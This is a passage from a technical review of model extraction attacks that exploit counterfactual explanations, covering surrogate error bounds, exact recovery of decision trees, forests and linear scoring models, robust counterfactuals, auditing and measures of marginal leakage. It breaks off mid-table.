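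If a point on the target's boundary is within δ of some counterfactual, the target's output changes by at most γ·δ between the two points, and the surrogate's by at most γ′·δ. The two models' outputs are equal at the counterfactual, so they differ by at most (γ + γ′)·δ at the boundary point. If both constants are 2 and δ is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.2, so where the target's probability of approval is 0.5, the surrogate's is between 0.3 and 0.7. For ReLU networks, Dissanayake and Dutta combine this argument with the grid. A cell of width w has a diagonal of w√d, which replaces δ, and the bound holds with the same probability as before.

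This guarantee is weaker because it limits the difference in probabilities rather than decisions. If the surrogate's output hardly changes near the boundary, an error of 0.01 in probability can move its decision boundary a long way. This approach also uses counterfactuals less efficiently than tangent planes do. Halving δ across a boundary of d − 1 dimensions takes 2^(d−1) times as many counterfactuals. For 11 features, that is 1,024 times as many, compared with the 32 times as many that tangent planes needed to halve their error. The bound also doesn't apply to decision trees, because their output jumps at every threshold.

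For linear models, inexact counterfactuals can still be very informative. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that can miss the closest counterfactual by an amount that depends on the query's distance r from the boundary. The attacker first queries the centre of the input space, then uses each counterfactual as the next query, in effect repeating the second step of DualCF.

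Suppose the service's error is at most r²/4, where r is the query's distance from the boundary, and the attacker uses each counterfactual as the next query. If the first query is 0.5 from the boundary, the second is at most 0.0625 away, the third 0.001 and the fourth 0.00000024. After the last query, the attacker draws a plane through the last counterfactual, perpendicular to the line joining it to that query. With 20 features, the share of wrong decisions is provably at most about 6% after four queries and four in a billion after five. The number of queries needed for an error of ε grows only as log log(1/ε).

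An attacker who sees only labels needs many more queries here. The number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)), which is close to 1/ε when there are many features. Lowd and Meek's method avoids this growth because it starts with an approved point and a refused one. Without them, an attacker may have to search for a small region of refusals in a corner of the space.

The result holds only if the counterfactuals are two-sided, which DualCF also requires, and if the error shrinks as the queries approach the boundary. If a lender rounds every suggestion to the nearest £1,000, the error is about the same at any distance, so repeated queries stop improving once their distance from the boundary is about the size of that error.

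### What the attacker already knows

The polytope bound applies to an attacker who knows only that the approval region is convex and smooth. An attacker who knows the form of the rule may need far fewer queries. For example, if the attacker knows that a lender compares x1·x2 with some threshold, the single counterfactual (2, 2) is enough to calculate that the threshold is 4. Approximating the region with nine tangents still left a small error.

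*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies this advantage systematically. In its main model, the learner knows both the family of rules and how the service picks counterfactuals, so it can discard every rule that would have produced a different answer. One query identifies a threshold on a single feature exactly. Two queries identify a box, a rule that sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, whatever the number of features. With labels alone, a box takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries. For example, an attacker who knows that the model sets a minimum for each feature can read all ten minimums from the corner that misled the tangent formula.

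The number of queries also depends on how close the counterfactual must be to the queried point. Mansouri and colleagues considered a service that may return any counterfactual within a radius chosen by the learner. Learning a threshold then takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries, which is no better than learning from labels alone.

For some rules, even the closest counterfactuals are almost useless for extraction. Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no features about each applicant. It approves anyone with a guarantor and refuses anyone with neither a guarantor nor a bank account. For people with an account but no guarantor, it applies a detailed rule to the other 18 features. The lender can truthfully tell anyone this rule refuses that they would be approved with a guarantor, and anyone it approves that they would be refused without their bank account. Each of these counterfactuals changes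 only one feature, so none could be closer, but neither reveals anything about the detailed rule.

An attacker must then rely on labels again. If the detailed rule approves only one combination of the 18 features, finding it can take 262,143 queries. This is a worst case because the lender can choose which of the equally close counterfactuals to return. A service that returned several different ones might reveal more. Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many labelled examples are needed to learn a family of models, gives no upper limit on the number of counterfactual queries.

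### Why a few hundred queries can be enough

Dissanayake and Dutta tested the polytope bound on spherical boundaries, which are known to be hard to approximate with flat faces. The approval region was the part of a ball of radius 1 around the corner (1, …, 1) that lies inside the unit cube. For several values of d, the number of features, the error fell faster than n^(−2/(d−1)).

The paper correctly describes the error's faster fall as consistent with an upper bound. But for a ball, Böröczky and Reitzner's formula gives the error's actual rate once n is large, so the faster fall most likely means that n was still too small for the formula to apply. The surrogate starts by approving the whole cube, and the first few planes cut away large volumes, which leaves less for later planes to remove.

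Fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs is also a poor measure in this test when there are many features. With ten features, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube, so a surrogate that refused everyone would have a fidelity of about 99.75%.

On real data, too, errors fell faster than the theoretical rate. In one test on Adult, which has 14 features in this version, doubling the queries from 100 to 200 reduced the clamped surrogate's disagreement with the target on test data from 11% to 7%. At the theoretical rate, it would have fallen only to about 10%. The absolute errors were also small. On COMPAS, which has 20 features, 400 queries were enough for 96% fidelity, even though n^(−2/(d−1)) is still 0.53 at 400 counterfactuals.

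These results don't test the theorem directly, because the surrogates were neural networks rather than polytopes and their targets' boundaries weren't necessarily convex. But they show that the slow rate offers a lender little protection. The theorem guarantees that one particular construction achieves at least that rate for large enough n, but it doesn't show that every attacker needs as many queries. Hoehner's result that the exponent can't be improved applies only to surrogates with flat faces.

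A neural network surrogate's weights affect its decisions everywhere, so a counterfactual near one part of the boundary also improves the surrogate elsewhere, provided the target is a similar kind of model. The targets in these experiments were also small. Dissanayake and Dutta cite evidence that trained ReLU networks have far fewer flat pieces than their size allows.

The shape of the boundary matters more than the number of input features. Where the boundary is nearly flat, one tangent plane is accurate over a wide area and τ is small. If a model has 20 features but bases its decisions on only three, its boundary curves only in those three directions. Halving the polytope's error then takes twice as many counterfactuals, as for a three-feature model, rather than the 724 times as many that the formula gives for 20 features.

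## 2025: exact recovery of decision trees and forests

The guarantees in the previous section don't cover decision trees, because a tree's output jumps at every threshold and its approval region is often a set of separate boxes, which isn't convex. Khouna and colleagues designed an attack for such boundaries. When it finishes, the attacker has a copy that makes exactly the same decisions as the target model, and proof that it does.

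A target model with two features between 0 and 1 might give class A when x2 is above 0.4 and x1 is at most 0.7, and class B otherwise. The closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is then (0.5, 0.4), where the tangent is the line x2 = 0.4. This line is the true boundary only up to x1 = 0.7, beyond which the target gives class B on both sides. An attacker who extended the line across the whole square, as the polytope method does, would misclassify the upper right corner, which is 18% of the square.

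Every piece of a decision tree's boundary is perpendicular to a feature axis, so the attacker only needs to learn the feature and threshold that define each piece. A tree has a finite number of these thresholds. The same holds for random forests and gradient boosting, which combine the outputs of many trees, and for credit scorecards that award points by income bracket.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

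The Tree Reconstruction Attack keeps a list of boxes still to be examined. At first the list contains one box, the entire input space.

1. The attacker takes the next box from the list, queries its centre and asks for a counterfactual inside the box.
2. If the service returns one, the attacker notes which features changed, splits the box at their new values and adds the parts to the list.
3. If the service reports that the box contains no counterfactual, the attacker gives the whole box the same decision as its centre and marks it as finished.
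4. The attacker repeats these steps until the list is empty.

Khouna and colleagues illustrate the method with a target whose first two splits are x2 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.7, followed by further splits. The simpler target above has only these two splits, and the attack on it takes five queries.

| Query | Box | Centre | Counterfactual in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | (0.5, 0.5), class A | (0.5, 0.4) | split at x2 = 0.4 |
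| 2 | x2 above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7), class A | just past (0.7, 0.7) | split at x1 = 0.7 |
| 3 | x2 up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2), class B | none | finished, class B |
| 4 | x2 above 0.4, x1 up to 0.7 | (0.35, 0.7), class A | none | finished, class A |
| 5 | x2 above 0.4, x1 above 0.7 | (0.85, 0.7), class B | none | finished, class B |

The attacker has a usable copy from the first query onwards. After each split, the attacker provisionally assigns the query's decision to one part and the counterfactual's decision to the other. In this example, the provisional copy is correct on 82% of the square after one query and on all of it after two. The attacker needs the last three queries only to confirm that the copy is complete.

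### Why an empty box is proof

The finished boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping. The attacker knows the decision at the centre of each box and that no input in the box gets a different decision. The copy therefore agrees with the target on every input, which is functional equivalence.

Labels can't prove that the decision is the same throughout a box when a feature is continuous. Even after checking a million points in the box, an attacker can't rule out a small region between them where the decision differs. The surrogate models from 2020 to 2024 have the same limitation.

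The proof depends on the strong assumption that the service accepts a box chosen by the attacker along with the query, searches only inside that box, and correctly reports when the box contains no counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, software that formulates the search as a mixed-integer linear program and so is guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual.

A recourse API might reasonably accept limits on some features, since an applicant whose income can't rise above a certain level, for example, would want suggestions that respect this. But the attack requires upper and lower limits on any feature, and it requires the service to distinguish between cases where no counterfactual exists within those limits and cases where the program didn't find one.

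Suppose the service ignores the box and returns the closest counterfactual anywhere. Query 4 in the table, at (0.35, 0.7), would then return a point on the line x2 = 0.4, which the attacker already knows. The attacker would still learn that no class B input lies within 0.3 of the query, but that disc covers only 28% of the square, while the box covers 42%. Further queries would add more discs, but a finite number of discs can't fill the strip along a straight edge, so the attacker could never prove that the whole box is class A.

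The attack also needs counterfactuals for both approvals and refusals. If the lender explains only refusals, the attacker can still find boxes in which everyone is refused, because a refused query with no counterfactual in the box shows that the box contains no approvals. But the attacker could miss a small region of refusals surrounded by approvals.

### Counterfactuals that are only locally optimal

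Khouna and colleagues require the service to return only a locally optimal counterfactual, meaning that no slightly different counterfactual is closer to the query. For the query (0.5, 0.5), a point just past (0.7, 0.5) qualifies because it lies directly across one of the model's thresholds, even though the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4) is closer. The point (0.5, 0.3) doesn't qualify, since (0.5, 0.31) is also a counterfactual and is closer.

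If the attacker split the square at 0.3 anyway, the final copy would still contain no errors. The part above 0.3 would include both classes, so the service would return another counterfactual there and the attacker would split that part again. But each overshoot creates a false threshold and requires extra queries, and if the service always overshoots, the process may never end.

An attacker can use label queries to correct a counterfactual that overshoots, moving it back towards the original input until just before the decision reverts. Khouna and colleagues suggest a line search for this. When several features have changed, searching along the straight line between the two points isn't enough. For the input (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual (0.6, 0.2), the search would stop at about (0.53, 0.4), which still changes x1 unnecessarily and would produce a false split at x1 = 0.53. The attacker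 has to move the features back one at a time, which takes perhaps ten or twenty label queries for each.

To test the weaker requirement, Khouna and colleagues wrote a simple program that looks for a counterfactual among the training records in the box, then among up to 1,000 random points, and refines the first one it finds. The attack worked about as well as with OCEAN, except on the Adult census data, where the copies came close to perfect fidelity without reaching it. The program sometimes found nothing in a box that did contain a counterfactual, so the attacker marked the box as finished too early. A locally optimal counterfactual is therefore enough for finding thresholds, but the proof still requires a search that always finds a counterfactual if the box contains one.

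### Competitive analysis

Khouna and colleagues measure the attack's efficiency by competitive analysis, a method for problems where an algorithm must act before it has all the information, such as mapping an unfamiliar building with a robot. It finds the worst-case ratio between the algorithm's cost and that of an optimal algorithm that has the entire input in advance (Larsen, 2024). For example, a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for £10 a day or buy them for £100. If they rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, at worst they spend £190 when £100 would have been enough, which gives a competitive ratio of 1.9.

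For model extraction, the ratio compares the number of queries made by the real attacker, who doesn't know where to look, with the number needed by an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it.

A bad first split makes the attacker use more queries, which is easiest to see with three possible decisions. Suppose a lender scales income and savings from 0 to 1. It refers anyone with savings above 0.8 to a manager. Among the rest, it approves those with an income above 0.6 and refuses the others. The attacker's first query, at (0.5, 0.5), gets a refusal, and the closest counterfactual raises income to 0.6. Splitting there cuts the manager's region in two, although income doesn't matter in that region. The attacker then has to find the savings threshold in each half and check the four resulting boxes. This takes seven queries in total, compared with five if the first split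 is on savings.

With only two decisions, a tree of this shape always takes five queries, because one of the two halves is then uniform.

In general, a tree with n different thresholds over m features, with si of them on feature i, divides the input space into at most (s1 + 1)·(s2 + 1)·…·(sm + 1) cells. This product is largest when every feature has the same number of thresholds, and then equals (1 + n/m)^m. If the attacker has to finish every cell separately, each cell takes one query, and so does each split. The search starts with one box and each split adds one, so there is one fewer split than there are cells. The total is therefore 2·(1 + n/m)^m − 1 queries.

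In the July 2025 version of the paper, Khouna and colleagues assume that the best possible attacker needs at least 2n + 1 queries, n to find the thresholds and n + 1 to confirm the leaves. This gives a competitive ratio of at most

(2·(1 + n/m)^m − 1)/(2n + 1)

In their slides for presenting the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Khouna and colleagues divide by n + 1 instead, probably because an attacker who already knows the thresholds doesn't need to find them. Dividing by n + 1 raises the ratio but doesn't change the number of queries.

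| Features (m) | Thresholds on each | Queries in the worst case | Ratio, July version | Ratio, slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 241 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 118,097 | about 2,880 | about 5,624 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,097,151 | about 51,150 | about 99,864 |

The last three rows all have 20 thresholds, so the worst case depends much more on how many features the tree uses than on how many thresholds it has.

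Khouna and colleagues also prove that no other pure divide-and-conquer attack has a better competitive ratio when there are at least two features. Such an attack splits a box at a counterfactual and then treats each part as a new problem. The result holds for any choice of query point, so starting from a corner or a random point instead of the centre doesn't help in the worst case. But it doesn't cover attackers who use what they learned in one box when examining another. In the lender example, an attacker who had found the savings threshold in the left half could try the same value in the right half, or check whether the two upper boxes form a single region. Khouna and colleagues name methods beyond divide-and-conquer as future work.

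### Experiments on single trees

Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. The datasets in which they turned categories into separate yes-or-no features have more features than the original data.

| Dataset | Records | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 41 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 5 |
| Default Credit | 29,623 | 14 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student Performance | 395 | 43 |

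The experiments used 40 decision trees per dataset, trained with five random seeds at each of eight depth settings, from a maximum depth of 4 to no limit. They measured fidelity on 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. The 2020 attack and DualCF each had a budget of 50 queries per node in the target tree. The Tree Reconstruction Attack had higher average fidelity than either at every budget on all five datasets.

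Path finding, the 2016 attack on trees, was the only other attack in the comparison that aims at functional equivalence. It usually needed orders of magnitude more queries, partly because it locates thresholds by bisection. Khouna and colleagues set it to a precision of 0.00001, which takes about 17 queries for each threshold in a range from 0 to 1, whereas a counterfactual gives the threshold directly. Path finding also needs an identifier for the leaf that each input falls into, while the newer attack needs the search within boxes. The comparison therefore reflects how informative the answers are as well as how well each attack uses them.

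The advantage was smaller for large trees trained on Adult and Student Performance, the two datasets with the most features. This fits the theory, because the more features a tree uses, the more often the attacker may have to find the same threshold again in different boxes.

### Forests on COMPAS

A random forest's decision can change only at a threshold in one of its trees. A single tree can therefore reproduce the whole forest, so the attack works on forests without modification. Path finding doesn't apply to forests because an input reaches many leaves, one in each tree.

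Khouna and colleagues attacked 25 forests trained on COMPAS. The table gives averages over five forests of each size. Every copy was exact.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries, closest counterfactuals | Queries, locally optimal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 138.8 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 147.6 | 149.2 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 129.6 | 130.4 |

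The forests of 50 trees had more than 9,000 nodes on average, yet about 148 queries were enough to recover each one. Each query either splits a box or finishes one, so these forests' decisions must fit into fewer than 148 boxes on average. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the trees. They estimate that, across all 25 forests, the number of queries grows as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with twice as many nodes takes about 30% more queries.

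The figures in the last column count only calls to the counterfactual service. They can't include the label queries that the simple program makes in its own search, since the program tries up to 1,000 random points before it stops searching a box. An attacker who had to refine the counterfactuals with labels would need more queries than the table shows.

COMPAS is also an easy test because its five features take few values. Three are binary, and if the other two had 20 values each, there would be only 3,200 possible inputs, so an attacker could copy any model by asking for the label of every one. The forest results show that redundancy can let an attacker copy a large model with few queries, but they don't show how many queries a forest would need with 40 features, some of them continuous. Khouna and colleagues' theory also covers gradient boosting, which they did not test.

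### Why heuristic counterfactuals made better surrogates

Khouna and colleagues found that the 2020 attack and DualCF usually did better with DiCE's varied counterfactuals than with the closest ones. This held for both forests and single trees, and for every kind of surrogate they tried. Most exceptions occurred when the attacks used many queries. On COMPAS, for example, the closest counterfactuals eventually worked as well or slightly better.

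The two-feature target shows that closest counterfactuals can be redundant. Queries at (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.5) all return points on the line x2 = 0.4, so the attacker learns only that threshold and nothing about x1. A more distant counterfactual might lie in the upper right corner and reveal that class B also occurs there.

The Tree Reconstruction Attack avoids this repetition because each new box excludes the thresholds the attacker has already found. It also uses the fact that the service found no closer counterfactual, whereas a surrogate trained in the ordinary way receives only two labelled points per query. Khouna and colleagues conclude that optimal counterfactuals give an attacker an advantage only if the attack uses their optimality.

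They couldn't use DiCE in their own attack, because it often failed to return a counterfactual when they restricted it to a box.

The same experiments also tested attacks on trees and forests, whereas the 2020 study had tried only neural networks against neural networks. Against these targets, a neural network surrogate always did worse than a surrogate of the target's own type, whose decision boundaries are also axis-aligned. Knowing the target's exact settings, such as its maximum depth, didn't help further and sometimes slowed the attack, apparently because the depth limit kept the surrogate from fitting the last details.

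## 2026: exact recovery of linear scoring models

The Tree Reconstruction Attack would never finish on the lender who approves when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 10, because no finite set of boxes can exactly match a slanted line. Otto and colleagues worked out how many exact counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear rule like this one. One is enough if the service uses Euclidean distance, and p + 1 are enough if it uses Manhattan distance, where p is the number of features.

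The results also apply to logistic regression. A lender who approves when the predicted probability is at least 50% is checking whether a weighted sum reaches a fixed level. Counterfactuals reveal that rule but not the probabilities, because multiplying the weights and the level by the same positive factor changes the probabilities without changing any decision.

### Smooth distances

One Euclidean counterfactual reveals a linear boundary because the line from the query to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary. For example, if the query (0, 0) returns (1.2, 1.6), the attacker can use 3 and 4 as the weights and 3·1.2 + 4·1.6 = 10 as the threshold.

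Otto and colleagues proved a more general result for any distance that is differentiable (has a definite slope in every feature) everywhere except at the query. At the closest counterfactual, the service can't shorten the distance by swapping a little income for savings while keeping the score at 10. A unit of savings adds 4/3 as much to the score as a unit of income, so the distance must also rise 4/3 as fast with savings as with income. An attacker who knows the distance formula can therefore calculate its slopes at the counterfactual, which are proportional to the lender's weights.

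Suppose the lender divides changes in income by 2 before measuring Euclidean distance, because income varies more than savings. The query (0, 0) then returns about (2.31, 0.77). To get the slopes, the attacker divides the income change by 2², which gives 0.58 and 0.77, again in the ratio 3 to 4. Without this correction, the attacker would conclude that income counts three times as much as savings.

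### Why corners hide the weights

Under Manhattan distance, the query (0, 0) returns (0, 2.5), because £25,000 of savings is a smaller change than the £33,300 of income that would also bring approval. The attacker learns that the weight of savings is 0.4 times the threshold and that the weight of income is no larger in absolute value. If the threshold is 10, income could have any weight from −4 to 4.

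This happens because Manhattan distance has a kink where income doesn't change, so moving income in either direction adds 1 to the distance per unit. If a unit of income changes the score by no more than a unit of savings does, replacing part of the change in savings with a change in income never shortens the distance. The counterfactual is therefore the same whether income's weight is 3, 1 or −2.

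At a kink, subgradients take the place of the gradient. For a distance function f and a change z0, a subgradient is any list of slopes v for which

f(z) ≥ f(z0) + v·(z − z0)

for every other change z. At the change (0, 2.5), the subgradients of Manhattan distance are all the pairs (v1, 1) with v1 between −1 and 1. Otto and colleagues proved that the model's weights must be proportional to one of the subgradients. A differentiable distance has only one, so it reveals the weights, but here there are infinitely many.

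A drawing shows the same thing. The points within a Manhattan distance of 2.5 from the query form a diamond, and the boundary touches it at a corner. Many lines can pass through a corner without cutting into the diamond, whereas a circle has only one tangent line at each point.

Maximum distance, which counts only the largest change to any feature, also has corners. It usually changes every feature by the same amount.

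| Distance | Counterfactual for (0, 0) | What it reveals | Queries that are enough for p features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1.2, 1.6) | the whole boundary | 1 |
| Manhattan | (0, 2.5) | savings' weight is 0.4 times the threshold, and income's is no larger | p + 1 |
| Maximum | (1.43, 1.43) | neither weight is negative, and together they are 0.7 times the threshold | p + 1 |

According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a literature review, most work on counterfactuals uses one of these three distances or counts how many features change. The theorems don't cover that count. By that measure, (0, 2.5) and (0, 3) are equally close to (0, 0), so a counterfactual needn't lie on the boundary.

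### Recovering the rule in p + 1 queries

An exact counterfactual always lies on the boundary, even when it doesn't show the boundary's direction. With p features, p linearly independent boundary points determine a linear rule. The attacker has to choose the queries carefully, because different queries can return the same point. Under Manhattan distance, for example, queries at (0, 0) and (0, 1) both return (0, 2.5).

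Otto and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by first finding the direction in which the service moves its queries.

1. The attacker queries a point such as (1, 0, …, 0) and records the change v between the query and its counterfactual.
2. They construct p new queries, consisting of v and p − 1 others that are at right angles to v and to each other.
3. They submit these queries. Each counterfactual equals its query plus or minus some multiple of v.
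4. They solve the resulting p equations for the weights and the threshold.

The queries already differ in directions other than v, so adding multiples of v can't make the counterfactuals redundant. The exception is when v's own counterfactual is the zero point. The threshold is then zero, and the other p − 1 counterfactuals are enough.

The paper illustrates the method with the boundary 2·x1 − x2 = 3 under maximum distance. The query (3, 0) returns (2, 1), so v is (−1, 1). Querying (−1, 1) returns (1, −1). If a1 and a2 are the weights and b the threshold, the two counterfactuals give

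2·a1 + a2 = b and a1 − a2 = b

Setting b to 1 gives a1 = 2/3 and a2 = −1/3, which is the original rule divided by three. The paper prints the second weight as +1/3, but that value doesn't satisfy the equations.

This example takes two queries instead of three because the first counterfactual is also a boundary point. Two queries are also enough for the lender's model under Manhattan distance. The queries (0, 0) and (1, 0) return (0, 2.5) and (1, 1.75), so one unit of income replaces 0.75 units of savings. An attacker who starts with zero for every feature needs only p queries, unless the threshold is zero.

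Otto and colleagues recommend distances with corners to protect linear models. For a model with 20 features, such a distance raises the number of queries needed to recover the model from 1 to about 20, while finding the boundary from labels alone would take about 200. The change protects against someone who has a single explanation, but it hardly slows an attacker who can automate queries.

### Robust counterfactuals

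A lender may have reasons to avoid counterfactuals that lie exactly on the boundary. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) describes a bank that promises someone a loan if they save a certain amount. By the time they have saved it, their working hours have fallen slightly and they still don't qualify under the model. In experiments on five datasets, shifts of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate the recommendations that required the least change.

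A robust counterfactual remains valid under any further change up to a chosen size, the margin. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that for a linear model, a robust counterfactual is an ordinary counterfactual for a higher threshold. If the lender allows a Euclidean margin of 0.2, or £2,000, the threshold rises from 10 to 11, because moving one unit at right angles to the boundary changes the score by 5. The query (0, 0) then returns (1.32, 1.76). The changes are still in the ratio 3 to 4, and an attacker who knows the margin can move 0.2 back towards the query to reach the boundary at (1.2, 1.6).

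For an approved applicant, the service has to overshoot in the other direction, to a score of 9. Otto and colleagues' equations therefore include the original decision for each queried point, which the attacker obtains with a label query. Under a distance with corners, these label queries double the total to p + 1 robust counterfactuals and p + 1 labels. Under a differentiable distance, they count one robust counterfactual and one label.

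The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the paper's query counts as upper bounds, and an attacker can often do without most of the labels. One of Otto and colleagues' corollaries implies that if the service measures the margin and the distance in the same way, moving back by the margin leads to the boundary, whichever side the query was on. The attacker can then use the ordinary algorithm, with one label to identify the approved side. In the setting of *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, the service returns the decision along with the counterfactual, so the labels require no extra queries.

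If the two measures differ, the attacker can query only refused applicants. With Manhattan distance and the same Euclidean margin, (0, 0) returns (0, 2.75) and (1, 0) returns (1, 2). Both points lie on the line 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 11, which is parallel to the boundary. The attacker recovers this line and shifts it by 0.2 to get the boundary.

Otto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the margin. An attacker who doesn't know it still gets the weights right but may mistake 11 for the threshold. The resulting copy makes the same decision as the lender on about 95% of the square where both features run from 0 to 4, but it wrongly refuses applicants who score between 10 and 11.

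An attacker can correct the threshold with ten labels on the segment from (0, 0) to (1.32, 1.76), which locate the boundary to within about £20. If the service also explains approvals, one more counterfactual gives the parallel line at 9, and the boundary is midway between the two lines, as in the DualCF attack by Wang and colleagues. A secret but fixed margin therefore adds only one counterfactual or about ten labels to the attack, however many features the model has.

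### Deducing decisions from other people's queries

Someone who collects explanations from other applicants can't choose the queries. Otto and colleagues asked which further decisions that person can infer with certainty from the answers they have. A decision is certain if every linear rule that fits those answers produces it.

Labels alone settle some decisions. If the lender refuses (1, 1) and approves (2, 2), it must also refuse (0, 0), because a straight boundary can cross the line through these points only once. In general, an input x is certain to be refused if

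x = Σ ui·ri − Σ wj·aj

where the ri are refused inputs, the aj are approved inputs, and the numbers ui and wj are non-negative with Σ ui − Σ wj = 1. For example, (0, 0) is 2·(1, 1) − 1·(2, 2). A standard linear program can check whether suitable numbers exist.

A counterfactual reveals more decisions, because the service also refuses everyone who is closer to the refused applicant than the counterfactual is. From the Manhattan counterfactual (0, 2.5) alone, the attacker can infer that the lender refuses anyone whose income and savings total less than 2.5, and approves anyone whose savings exceed their income by at least 2.5. Together these groups cover 27% of the square. The counterfactual under maximum distance reveals the decisions for 54% of the square, and the Euclidean one reveals them all. If the attacker also knows that extra income never counts against an applicant, the Manhattan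 share rises to 57%.

This method gives a decision for an input only when that decision is certain, whereas a trained surrogate gives every input a prediction that may be wrong. For ordinary counterfactuals, standard optimisation software can efficiently check whether a decision is certain. For robust counterfactuals, this check is generally intractable if it uses all the available information, so Otto and colleagues use only part of it and can determine fewer decisions.

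### Auditing a linear model

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) had already used the direction of Euclidean counterfactuals to audit confidential models. Its auditor checks whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as a postcode that may stand in for race. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can alter a decision, which in a linear model means that the feature's weight isn't zero. One counterfactual is enough to check this, because it changes every feature with a non-zero weight and no others.

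Without explanations, an auditor could submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspect feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such change. Learning the whole linear model from labels would take on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the error.

Like extraction from a single counterfactual, the audit depends on Euclidean distance. Under Manhattan distance, the counterfactual (0, 2.5) leaves income unchanged, so an auditor applying the same test would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income. A service that never suggests changing someone's sex would likewise hide a model's dependence on sex. The auditor would then have to vary the feature in the queries, as the attacker does.

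Yadav and colleagues also considered a dishonest company. If every answer comes from a substitute model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can query the counterfactual to check that its decision differs from the original input's, then sample points closer to that input. If any of those points also gets a different decision, the counterfactual wasn't the closest. Yadav and colleagues acknowledged that their auditor partly extracts the model, and suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

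### When the answers are not exact

Oksuz and colleagues note that the recovery results hold "under explicit oracle assumptions", meaning the service must answer in a specified way. Otto and colleagues assume that every counterfactual is exactly optimal and that every feature is continuous and unrestricted.

Exact answers are realistic for linear models. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) showed that the search for the closest counterfactual under weighted Manhattan distance can be written as a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

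Some approximate methods also preserve the information an attacker needs. With squared Euclidean distance, the penalty formula of Wachter and colleagues moves the query in exactly the direction of a linear model's weights, even if the program stops short of the boundary. In the first section's example, it moved (1, 1) to (1.35, 1.46), and the changes before rounding are in the ratio 3 to 4. The attacker gets the correct weights and only has to adjust the threshold.

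Rounding distorts the weights, but an attacker can reduce the effect by spacing the queries further apart. Suppose the lender uses Manhattan distance and rounds savings up to the next £1,000. The queries (0, 0) and (1, 0) return savings of 2.5 and 1.8, so a unit of income appears to replace 0.7 units of savings instead of the true 0.75. Using (3, 0) as the second query returns 0.3 and gives a better estimate, 0.73.

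### Restricted and categorical features

Limits on the suggested changes can mislead an attacker who relies on a single counterfactual. If the lender uses Euclidean distance but never suggests savings above £10,000, the query (0, 0) returns (2, 1). The one-query method then produces the rule 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 5, which matches the lender's decisions on only 83% of the square. If the lender treats income as immutable, the same query returns (0, 2.5), as it does under Manhattan distance.

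Otto and colleagues don't address these cases. The counterfactuals still lie on the boundary, so an attacker who suspects a restriction can ignore the direction of the change and collect p independent boundary points. An immutable feature doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still vary it in the queries. The algorithm's queries may also need adjusting, since an application form would reject the negative income in (−1, 1). The attacker can choose points around a plausible applicant instead.

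Categorical features are a greater obstacle. When Wachter and colleagues treated race, coded as 0 or 1, as a continuous variable, their program produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The other features could vary continuously, so the result can still lie on the boundary.

If every change is a jump, however, the counterfactual usually lands beyond the boundary. Suppose the lender gives 5 points for a guarantor, and an applicant with 7 points, 3 short of approval, learns that adding a guarantor would be enough. The attacker can conclude only that a guarantor is worth at least 3 points. Credit scorecards that award points by income bracket have only jumps, so an attacker would need the Tree Reconstruction Attack for them, even though they add up points like a linear model.

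## How much counterfactuals add, and how far countermeasures reduce it

An attacker can copy many models from labels alone, so a successful attack on a service that offers counterfactuals doesn't show that the counterfactuals made it possible. Oksuz and colleagues propose isolating their contribution by comparing the same attacker with and without them:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attack, M a measure of its success such as fidelity, o the service's ordinary output, e the explanations, K what the attacker already knows, and Q the number of queries allowed. The difference Δ is the marginal leakage. If 500 queries give 88% fidelity without counterfactuals and 95% with them, the marginal leakage is 7 percentage points. One can also compare the number of queries needed to reach the same fidelity. If labels alone take 2,000 queries to reach 95%, the counterfactuals reduce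 the number of queries by 1,500.

How much an explanation adds to leakage depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. The review highlights one clean comparison, in which attackers trained surrogates of image classifiers with and without maps of the most influential parts of each image. The maps raised accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 points on two datasets of simple images, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

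### Comparisons in the published attacks

Most experiments with counterfactuals compared something else.

| Attack | Compared with | What differs |
|---|---|---|
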